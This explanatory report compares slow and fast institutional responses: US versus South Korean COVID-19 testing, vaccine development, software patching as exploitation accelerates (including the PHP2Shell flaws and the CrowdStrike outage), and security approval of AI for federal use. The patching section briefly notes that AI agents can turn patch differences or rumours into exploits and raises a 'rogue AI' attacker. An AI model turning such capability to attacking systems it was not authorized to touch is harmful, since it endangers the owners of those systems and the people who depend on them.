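Investigators know which warnings turned out to be true. The Commission could follow four planes through the morning, while the people on duty had to pick them out from thousands and deal with false reports of other hijackings. Hurricane Georges had also looked dangerous until it turned, so the case for evacuating early before Katrina was less obvious at the time than it looks now. The House committee judged officials largely by comparing their actions with what the plans required. That method is good at finding missed deadlines, but it doesn't show how much meeting them would have helped. The White House cautioned that the narrative in its own review was not definitive, and it had withheld some documents from the House.

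The 9/11 Commission checked the tapes and logs and found that NEADS first heard about United 93 four minutes after it crashed. This corrected the May 2003 testimony of NORAD officials, who said they had learned about the flight at 9:16, when it had not yet been hijacked. Their timeline would have given them 47 minutes to stop the plane, and the obvious remedy would have been quicker permission to shoot. Because NEADS heard so late, the link between the FAA and the military needed repair more urgently.

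## The delay in American COVID-19 testing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first American COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, one day after receiving the complete application. This approval was quick, unlike the approval air traffic controllers waited for on September 11. But the FDA authorized no other test until 29 February, and most laboratories that received the first one could not get it to work. South Korea authorized its first commercial test also on 4 February. By 25 February, South Korea had tested more than 35,000 people and the United States had tested 425, according to figures from a congressional hearing that Kim (2022) quotes in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*.

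### How the CDC became the only supplier

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 10 January. Other laboratories could then design a PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until a fluorescent probe can detect it. A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin did so within days, and the World Health Organization (WHO) posted its method on 13 January. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was already working on its own test, as it usually does for new diseases. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General at the CDC's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, says that the timing and American approval rules both influenced the CDC's decision not to use the WHO's test.

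In normal times, American hospitals and universities can generally use tests they have developed themselves without FDA review. This changed when HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January and, on 4 February, opened the way for emergency use authorizations (EUAs). An EUA is a temporary permission that requires less evidence than ordinary approval. It speeds up the release of a new vaccine, but it was an extra requirement for a hospital's own test, experts told The Japan Times (2020). The FDA worried that wrong results would do more damage in an emergency and that opportunists would sell bad tests. Congress had created EUAs in 2004, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, mainly to get drugs and vaccines quickly to people exposed in an attack.

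Any laboratory could legally apply for an EUA, but it had to show that its test worked on patient samples or other viral material, which most developers struggled to get until mid to late March. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) adds that many laboratories did not know they could apply. The FDA expected the CDC's test to be enough at first and had no plan for its failure. A rule meant to guarantee quality had therefore left the country with one source of tests, so a fault in that source stopped nearly every laboratory from testing. An agency that had approved only one AI system for its defences would face the same risk if that system failed.

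| 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First confirmed case | First confirmed case |
| 27–29 January | CDC is preparing its test | Officials meet manufacturers, invite applications and publish a test method |
| 4 February | FDA authorizes the CDC's test | First commercial test authorized |
| 7–8 February | Laboratories start to report faulty kits | 47 medical institutions start testing |
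| 18–21 February | Seven public health laboratories are using the test | Officials find an outbreak at a church in Daegu and start testing about 9,000 members |
| 26–29 February | FDA allows a workaround, then lets laboratories use their own tests | New cases in Daegu peak at 741 a day |

### The faulty kits

The CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. The laboratory had never manufactured test kits and had no written procedures for doing so. Its head, Stephen Lindstrom, had helped create the agency's successful test for H1N1 flu while working in a larger laboratory. He asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time. He also needed synthetic viral material to check the test. Outside manufacturers could not start on it for at least two weeks, so another CDC laboratory made it in the same space as the kit's ingredients. That laboratory would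 normally have avoided this because of the risk of contamination.

Each kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genome, called N1, N2 and N3. The CDC had included N3 in case the virus mutated elsewhere. If only one or two of the three gave a signal, the result was inconclusive. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues later tested kits from the first batch on samples containing only water (*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, 2021). N3 gave a false signal in 97% of the samples and N1 in 2%. Some of the material was 21 months old by then, and N3 gets worse with age, so it may have failed less often in February 2020.

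Synthetic viral material had contaminated the N1 component, probably while the ingredients were in a laboratory for quality checks, though an outside expert told BuzzFeed News (*The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*) that chemical analysis could not establish where it happened. The N3 component had a design flaw that allowed its probe to stick to another ingredient and produce a signal when no virus was there.

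The CDC could have caught the problem. Its staff were using two incompatible document systems and had about four versions of the quality-control procedure. On 6 February, a final check with the correct version suggested that the kits could fail 33% of the time. According to NPR's *CDC Report*, there was still time to hold the kits back, but Lindstrom decided to release them. Lee and colleagues, however, date the first shipments to 5 February. The CDC had never set a pass mark, so the decision was Lindstrom's. Managers had pressed the team about deadlines, but none of them oversaw the scientific work. The CDC needed a more careful check at this stage, even if it took a few days longer.

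### Sixteen days to drop one component

On 10 February the CDC told the FDA that ten laboratories were having trouble with N3, and two days later the number was 26. The CDC suspected a manufacturing fault and began replacing the kits. On 15 February it began to consider letting laboratories use their existing kits without N3. The FDA agreed on 26 February, after the CDC supplied data showing that this was safe. In *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, CDC scientists compared results from 2,437 specimens with and without N3, and every positive and negative result agreed.

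Laboratories could have used this workaround without knowing why N3 had failed. An FDA official who inspected the CDC's laboratories in late February blamed contamination and concluded that the design was sound. That was partly wrong, but the CDC did not publish its finding of a design flaw until December 2021. The workaround would not have helped the six laboratories that also had trouble with N1, but it would have helped most of the others.

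The FDA was also slow to notice how little testing was being done. It dealt with the developers of tests, not the laboratories using them, and assumed that dozens of laboratories were running the CDC's test. It learned otherwise from news reports. When it asked on 21 February, the CDC said that only seven public health laboratories were using the test, but that these and the CDC's laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. This may have been true by the CDC's criteria. Fortune (2020) reports that until late February the CDC generally limited testing to people with symptoms who had been to an affected country or met a confirmed case. Those limits hid the shortage by keeping demand low, and would have kept testing low even if the kits had worked perfectly.

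In Seattle, the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu already had nasal swabs from a flu study. Officials told her team not to test them for the coronavirus, partly because the team's laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients. The team began testing anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad.

### South Korea's ten days

South Korea had made its own mistakes in 2015, when a businessman brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) home and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected he had it. The outbreak infected 186 people, and five patients accounted for 153 of them. At first the national disease agency did all the testing. When private hospitals joined in, they had no approved kits and had to work out which research products were safe to use.

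The South Korean government then created an emergency approval route for diagnostic kits and began meeting regularly with private experts. It first used the route in 2016 for Zika and MERS tests. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that getting Zika testing into private laboratories took about 60 days. For COVID-19, it took 10 days, because officials could reuse the procedures and both tests relied on PCR.

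On 27 January 2020, with four known cases, South Korean officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised them quick approval. Two days later, the country's disease agency published its own test method for them to copy. It compared each company's kit with that method, while hospitals trained their staff and passed a proficiency test. Capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Korea kept an independent check that the American system lacked. According to FDAnews' *FDA Evaluates South Korea's COVID Diagnostic Test Maneuvering During Pandemic*, the Korean agency did its own testing, while the FDA accepted performance data from the manufacturers.

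Park and colleagues work for the agency they praise, but the testing figures support their account. The averages below are rough because the published totals mix counts of tests with counts of people tested.

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Total by 25 February | 425 | 35,000 |
| Average per day since 20 January | 12 | 970 |
| Total by about 17 March | 60,000 | 290,000 |
| Average per day since 25 February | 2,800 | 12,000 |

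South Korea's per-capita testing lead over the United States shrank from about 500 to 1 in late February to about 30 to 1 in mid-March. American testing capacity later caught up, according to *The Red Flag of Emergency Use Authorization* (2023).

### What the delay cost

Nobody knows how many people died because of the delay. In May 2020, researchers at Columbia University estimated that about 36,000 fewer Americans would have died by 3 May if social distancing had begun a week earlier. This estimate is relevant to the testing delay only if earlier test results would have persuaded officials to act sooner. They might have, since the country closed down quickly in March once the outbreaks were visible.

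The result also depends heavily on how fast the virus was spreading. If infections doubled every five days, they would have grown 32-fold in the 25 days when the CDC's test was the only authorized one. But a test only finds infections, and patients must still be isolated and their contacts traced. Britain had a working test by the end of January and still suffered one of Europe's worst first waves. South Korea combined testing with tracing and isolation, so its success can't be credited to testing alone. The delay very likely cost some lives, but the evidence is not good enough to estimate how many.

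### What happened without review

On 24 February the public health laboratories asked the FDA to let them use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA agreed that qualified laboratories could start testing as soon as they had checked their tests and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to submit a full application. Seven laboratories started testing under this policy within a week, and 245 had started by 11 May.

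Many of the laboratories' tests were flawed. Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later reviewed 125 applications and found such problems in 82. Some of the problems were fixable, and the HHS Office of Inspector General could not say how much harm the flawed tests did.

The FDA relaxed its rules further for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. On 16 March it let companies sell them without authorization, and 164 were on the market by the end of April, some falsely marketed as able to diagnose COVID-19. FDA officials have since called the policy flawed. By November the agency had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted products.

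Korea's approach of quick but independent checks looks better than either American policy, but the checks need laboratories, staff and samples that a government has to arrange beforehand. In May 2022, GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that it was still unclear how the FDA would handle unauthorized tests in another emergency.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American government did much better with vaccines. Moderna, a US biotechnology company, finalized its vaccine design within days of the publication of the virus's genome, so trials and manufacturing took up almost all the remaining time. Companies normally finish trials before they prepare for manufacturing, because few will pay for a factory before they know the product works. No vaccine had previously gone from the laboratory to approval in less than about four years.

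Operation Warp Speed, which HHS and the Pentagon launched in May 2020, paid for vaccine testing and manufacturing to overlap. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure would not stop the programme. While the trials were still running, it financed factories and ordered doses, including 100 million from Moderna for about $1.5 billion. Congress had already provided the money, so officials did not have to wait for the next budget. If a vaccine failed its trials, the government would lose its investment, but the public would not have received the vaccine.

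The programme did not shorten the trial stage that tested whether the vaccines worked. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer about 44,000, and each compared its vaccine with a placebo. The FDA required at least 50% effectiveness and about two months of safety data after the last dose, and it kept the safety requirement despite White House objections. Of the 170 COVID-19 cases in Pfizer's main analysis, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine was about 95% effective (1 − 8/162). The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, 21 days after the company applied, and Moderna's a week later.

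Warp Speed was only part of the reason vaccines came quickly. Pfizer accepted no American money for development, only an advance order worth $1.95 billion, and it still finished first. American law also suited vaccines better than tests. South Korea's emergency route covered diagnostic kits but not vaccines, and the country began vaccinating about ten weeks after the United States. It also had far fewer infections, though, and less reason to hurry.

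The programme focused much less on administering doses, which it left largely to states, hospitals and pharmacies. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020. About 12 million doses had been shipped by then, but only about 3 million people had received one.

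## Software patching against faster exploitation

Software patches go out faster than users install them, much as the United States shipped COVID-19 vaccines faster than it administered them. A patch is an update that repairs a flaw in a program. The program's maker can send it worldwide in minutes, but it protects a machine only once the owner installs it, which often takes weeks or months. Attackers often strike before the patch exists.

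### From a reported flaw to a patched machine

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that a government agency runs on its web servers. She reports it privately to the program's maker, who confirms it, writes a fix and checks that the fix doesn't cause new faults. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until the fix is released, because anyone who heard about it could attack the machines that run the program. This arrangement is called an embargo. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

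The agency's own work starts when the maker releases the patch. The times below are invented, but weekly approval meetings and monthly maintenance windows are common.

| Step | Why it exists | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The agency has to find every machine that runs the program | 5 |
| Testing | A patch can break other software that relies on the program | 7 |
| Change approval | A board checks that changes don't conflict and that staff can reverse them | 7 |
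| Maintenance window | Servers may have to restart, so the agency waits for a time when users can do without them | 14 |
| Deployment | Staff patch machines in batches, so that a bad patch can't disable all of them | 4 |
| **Total** | | **37** |

Installing the patch on one machine may take only minutes, but the agency spends 21 of these 37 days waiting for a meeting and then for a slot in the calendar.

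Taking inventory of software can be harder than it looks, because programs are often hidden inside other products. In an article on longform.social, Mit Patel, who runs the security company Assurix, doubts that agencies can find every system they own and prove that a patch reached it. "Most can't, whether it's day 3 or day 30," he says.

### Time-to-exploit

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, works with other Google researchers to track time-to-exploit, the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw it fixes. A negative figure means that, on average, the attack came first. The figure was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely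 exploit flaws before a patch is out.

The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the average is −7 days. A few extreme cases can also change the average a lot. Mandiant excluded 15 outliers from its 2023 average of five days, and including them would have raised it to 47.

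The average also counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts confirmed exploitation at 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022, so such a measure leaves out more than 99% of flaws. Recent years look faster partly because slow cases, such as a 2025 flaw first exploited in 2028, can't be in the data yet. But investigators also miss some early attacks, which makes attackers look slower than they are. The report's figures come from investigations of targeted attacks (Mandiant, 2026), whose victims probably face more skilled opponents than most organizations do.

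Rapid7 instead measured how long a flaw takes to enter the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue is maintained by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Attackers have therefore very probably become faster, but the −7-day figure is much less exact than it looks.

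### How long owners take

Owners are far slower. The rating agency Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch other flaws, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The exploited flaws were therefore patched only about three weeks sooner. Moody's published the figures in October 2026, but they use data from February and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

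Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median patching time of 43 days, up from the year before. CISA officials quote the figure in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* and add that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38%. Because about three-quarters of the flaws were not fully fixed, the median presumably covers only those that were, which would help explain why it is so much lower than Moody's figure.

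The exposure window is the owner's response time minus the time-to-exploit. The table uses the same three response times for every period, so the window changes between periods only because attackers get faster.

| Period | Time-to-exploit (days) | Window if owner takes 3 days | 43 days | 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 0 | 11 | 55 |
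| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 38 | 82 |
| 2024 | −1 | 4 | 44 | 88 |
| 2025 | −7 | 10 | 50 | 94 |

These windows are rough because they subtract an average from a median and assume that a patch is released when the flaw is disclosed. But an owner who took 43 days to patch would have beaten the average attacker in 2018 and would now be exposed for seven weeks. Even an owner who patched immediately on release would be exposed for the seven days before it, and faster approval inside the agency could not remove those days.

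But most owners don't face an attack on the first possible day. Attackers tend to save an unknown flaw for valuable targets, because each use risks revealing it. Other attackers join in once the patch is public. In 2025 at least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patches, and three more did afterwards, according to Help Net Security. Prompt patching could have stopped the later attacks, though not the early ones.

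Delays in installing software patches can cause serious harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that spread by itself from machine to machine, infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier for the flaw that the worm exploited.

### When a rumour is enough

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed. Turning that difference into a working attack used to take an expert days or weeks, so many flaws weren't worth the effort. AI agents can now do much of this work quickly and cheaply. With open-source software, they can start as soon as a maintainer posts the fix, which may be before the official release.

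Attackers can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that his AI agents could locate a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his warning that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch. This is one expert's experience with software he knows well, so it is poor evidence of how often a rumour would be enough for somebody else.

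Faster exploitation makes embargoes riskier. A software maker may want to warn large users early so they can prepare, but each one it tells might leak the news. If 10 organizations each independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 50 organizations, it would be 64%. A vague leak used to give an attacker little help, but now it might be enough to find the flaw.

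### Three days for the worst flaws

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason, since attackers who use it may leave defenders even less time after a patch. A binding operational directive is compulsory, but this one excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Four questions determine the deadline:

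- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

A flaw that meets all four conditions, including total control, gets the three-day deadline, and the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines can be as long as 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA studied one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws needed fixing in three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Letting staff postpone many fixes is meant to free them for the few urgent ones.

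The directive harmonizes two older ones, according to CISA's announcement (2026). One dealt with systems connected to the internet. The other created the catalogue in 2021 and typically gave agencies 14 days to fix a flaw. An analyst in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* compares that window with the new one. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize them for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

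There is no compliance record yet, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, has made matching rules mandatory from the same date. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days, and that he expects such deadlines to be frequent. Patel thinks agencies that reliably meet a 14-day deadline will probably manage three days, and that the rest will miss by as much as before. Another expert in the longform.social article objected that two or three days leaves very little time for testing, especially on complex systems.

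### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in it during an OpenAI-funded audit. Some weeks later, the Google-owned security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one. Both flaws let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

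Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz also used a Google model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers took two weeks to build working exploits from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. Calif said it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Attackers with similar knowledge could therefore have found the flaws too.

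OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination, in which PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes while Cloudflare and other companies prepared protections. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers this a model of cooperation that broke down just before the end, when word got out before the patches were ready. The European Union's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to take systems offline. Krazit reports that many websites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out.

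PHP released the fixes on Wednesday 21 October. Amazon then reported attempts to exploit the flaws since 17 October, four days before the release (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Mass activity began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

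The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks reported successful attacks and then retracted the reports. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation as of 26 October. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had set up to favour the attacker.

Three days later the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The attackers had narrowed about 19,000 devices to 240 targets and pursued only two of the compromised firewalls further, both apparently belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government. Firewall owners may not know that their devices contain PHP, and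 they usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

The time-to-exploit here was −4 days if the attempts of 17 October count as attacks, but about +2 days if only the break-ins that Dream reported count.

CISA added the flaws to its catalogue in the week of 26 October and gave federal agencies until Thursday the 29th, eight days after the patches and 12 days after the first recorded attempt. The three-day deadline, the strictest, applies only to flaws in the catalogue, so it can start well after a patch is available. An agency that waited until the deadline to patch would have been vulnerable throughout the attacks of 23 and 24 October.

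The early warning surely helped, but defenders were also lucky that most of the available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions and had to be adapted to each kind of server. Trail of Bits, a security firm, says it has built a reliable exploit for ordinary servers, which it has not released. The result might have been much worse if criminals had had one on 21 October. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and the emergency release covered only four recent ones. Owners of servers running older versions have to upgrade, which may break their websites.

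OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets maintainers decide who is told about a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. A mistake in the rules crashed 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of those running Windows. Hospitals postponed appointments, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

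CrowdStrike's analysis found that the rules expected 21 pieces of input while the software supplied only 20. An automatic checker had missed the mismatch. The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But it sent detection rules to everybody at once, because the rules had to keep up with new attacks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and getting nearly all of them working took about ten days.

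If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and the rest would have received good rules only slightly late. The company has since adopted staged releases for its rules as well. In the earlier example, the agency could save seven days by holding its approval meeting on the day testing ends, as many as it would save by skipping the tests.

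### Where defenders have the advantage

Defenders can look for flaws in their own software before anyone attacks it, often with better AI than criminals have. Moody's analysts think high computing costs and restricted access to the best models still limit AI-driven attacks, though probably not for long. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten.

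That lead is shorter than it sounds. The PHP fixes took about two months, and with Moody's median of 87 days added, it would be nearly five months before half of the machines were safe. A rogue AI might also be a frontier model itself, which would leave defenders with no lead in ability. Government defenders may not have the best tools either. CISA has had to wait for access to Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and agencies generally need a security authorization before running such a system.

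Finding more flaws also creates more patches to install. Microsoft set records for security fixes in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026, according to Poireault, and system owners who were already falling behind have to install them all. AI can help write and test patches, but an owner with a monthly maintenance window will still wait for that window to install them.

Automatic updates avoid most of that wait. The owner agrees once, and the maker then installs each patch without asking again, as happens with phones and web browsers. This suits an office laptop better than a hospital scanner, which might restart while a patient is inside it. Automatic updating also makes the maker an attractive target. In 2020 about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that Russian spies had tampered with.

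Network companies can also block attacks before they reach a server. Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of websites, so one new filter can protect many owners who have not patched yet. A filter may miss a new version of the attack, so it mostly gives owners more time to patch.

Isolating a server from the internet can protect it even before a patch exists, because attackers can no longer send it requests. CISA's directive makes public exposure one of its four criteria, and Tenable, a security company, describes how deadlines vary with it. An agency can therefore get more time by disconnecting a machine. But a bank that goes offline also cuts off its customers, which it might accept for a day or two but not for the 43 days that owners typically take to fix a flaw. Isolation is least disruptive for machines that never needed a public connection, and agencies can disconnect those before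 anyone finds the next flaw.

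## Security approval of AI for US government use

A federal agency that wants to use AI to find flaws in its software usually needs an authorization to operate (ATO) first, because the AI will read the agency's data and connect to its network. A senior official grants the ATO by signing to accept the security risk. Getting one takes 210 days on average across the government, according to Tony Brannum, a technology official at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) quoted by MeriTalk. People outside government can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained model, without waiting for this approval.

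### Five steps and a signature

The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to summarize benefit claims.

1. Staff categorize the system as low, moderate or high by judging the harm if somebody leaked the claims, altered them or made the chatbot unavailable.
2. They select security controls, such as encryption and activity logs, and put them in place. NIST's starting list for a moderate system has 287.
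3. An assessor tests the controls and reports any that don't work.
4. A senior official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
5. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs. A large change can send it back for another assessment.

Strictly speaking, only the fourth step gives permission. Much of the rest is paperwork, and Brannum thinks agencies could save months by automating it and sharing their results.

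Signing also exposes the official personally, because if the chatbot leaks claims, investigators will know who accepted the risk. There may be nobody to blame for a year's delay, since each reviewer only asked for one more document. Officials rarely resign because an ATO took too long, but the director of the Office of Personnel Management resigned in July 2015 after hackers stole records on 21.5 million people from the agency.

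Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot would save the agency $2 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million breach. The expected gain is then $1.8 million a year, so a 210-day delay costs the agency about $1 million. The official gets none of that money but would have to answer for a breach, so asking for another test is safer for the official.

Nick Polk, who directs cybersecurity at the White House budget office, described the result at the conference MeriTalk covered: "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'". Victoria Yan Pillitteri of NIST blamed agency culture. She said agencies treat the controls as a checklist instead of choosing the ones that suit the job, and that an agency with a pressing need could finish an ATO very quickly. The rules probably do allow this. But a completed checklist is also an official's best defence after a breach,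 so urging officials to take more risk is unlikely to work unless someone is also held accountable for delays.

### FedRAMP's shorter reviews

FedRAMP approves cloud services so that agencies don't each have to examine the same product from scratch. An independent assessor tests the service, FedRAMP checks the results, and agencies reuse them. Each agency still signs its own authorization to operate (ATO), which covers how its staff will use the service, and FedRAMP expects it to do its own monitoring afterwards. In fiscal year 2025, agencies issued 350 new ATOs that reused FedRAMP's work (FedRAMP, 2025).

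The published durations cover different parts of this process.

| Measure | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ATO average | 210 days | One agency's approval of a system of any kind |
| USDA's fastest ATOs | About 2 months | The same, "in some cases" |
| FedRAMP final review | Under 30 days, down from over a year | FedRAMP's check of a finished application |
| Entire FedRAMP process, around late 2024 | 2–3 years | Everything up to FedRAMP approval, once an agency had agreed to sponsor the service |
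| Target for priority AI services | 2 months | From joining the priority list to being able to meet FedRAMP's newer requirements |

FedRAMP shortened its final review by putting nearly all its staff on a backlog of almost 90 services. It also stopped trying to eliminate every risk and concentrated on giving agencies the information to judge risks themselves. But if a service once needed 30 months, including 15 in final review, cutting that review to one month would still leave a total of 16 months.

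The two-month target dates from August 2025, when FedRAMP (2025) began moving some AI chatbots to the front of the queue. To qualify, a chatbot had to keep customers' data separate and have either demand from five large agencies or a recommendation from a council of agency technology chiefs. OpenAI planned to finish the process for ChatGPT Enterprise, the first on the list, by early November, about 11 weeks after the policy took effect, and only at the lowest security level.

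These chatbots used a pilot version of FedRAMP 20x, a newer process that relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents. With *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP opened the process to all providers under rules published in June. Applications at the low and moderate levels opened on 31 August. The rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the older process on 11 June 2027. Providers now largely choose their own security methods and justify them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

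For AI, the rules on changes to an approved service probably matter more. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change took 4 to 12 months. At that pace, a new model could be out of date before an agency was allowed to use it. FedRAMP has been replacing approval requests with notifications, so providers can update a service without asking first. The 2026 rules also require quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

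OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). By 4 August, it was available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The lag was at most 26 days, which would have been impossible if approval had taken even four months.

### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

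On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. His strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, makes meeting that deadline a main criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). It also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

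The strategy pushes for "reciprocity", in which one part of the Pentagon accepts another's ATO. It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board meets monthly, so a problem that comes up just after a meeting could use up the entire 30 days unless somebody escalates it. Any office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days, so refusals now leave a record, as approvals do. The strategy sets no such deadline for justifying the refusal or delay of an ATO.

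GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, is one way to check the 30-day rule. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and up to 3 million people can use it.

| Product | Start of the count | On GenAI.mil | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public release, February 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Public release, 9 July 2026 | Not yet on 31 August | More than 53 days |
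| ChatGPT, first version | Announcement, 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |

Neither model met the 30-day target. The eight-week figure comes from a Google executive quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), who presented it as an achievement. Users already had a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro for several weeks, so on a generous count Google may have come close to 30 days. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that ChatGPT arrived with an older model, GPT-5.4, and cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon". Elon Musk's Grok joined the same day, while a contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude out.

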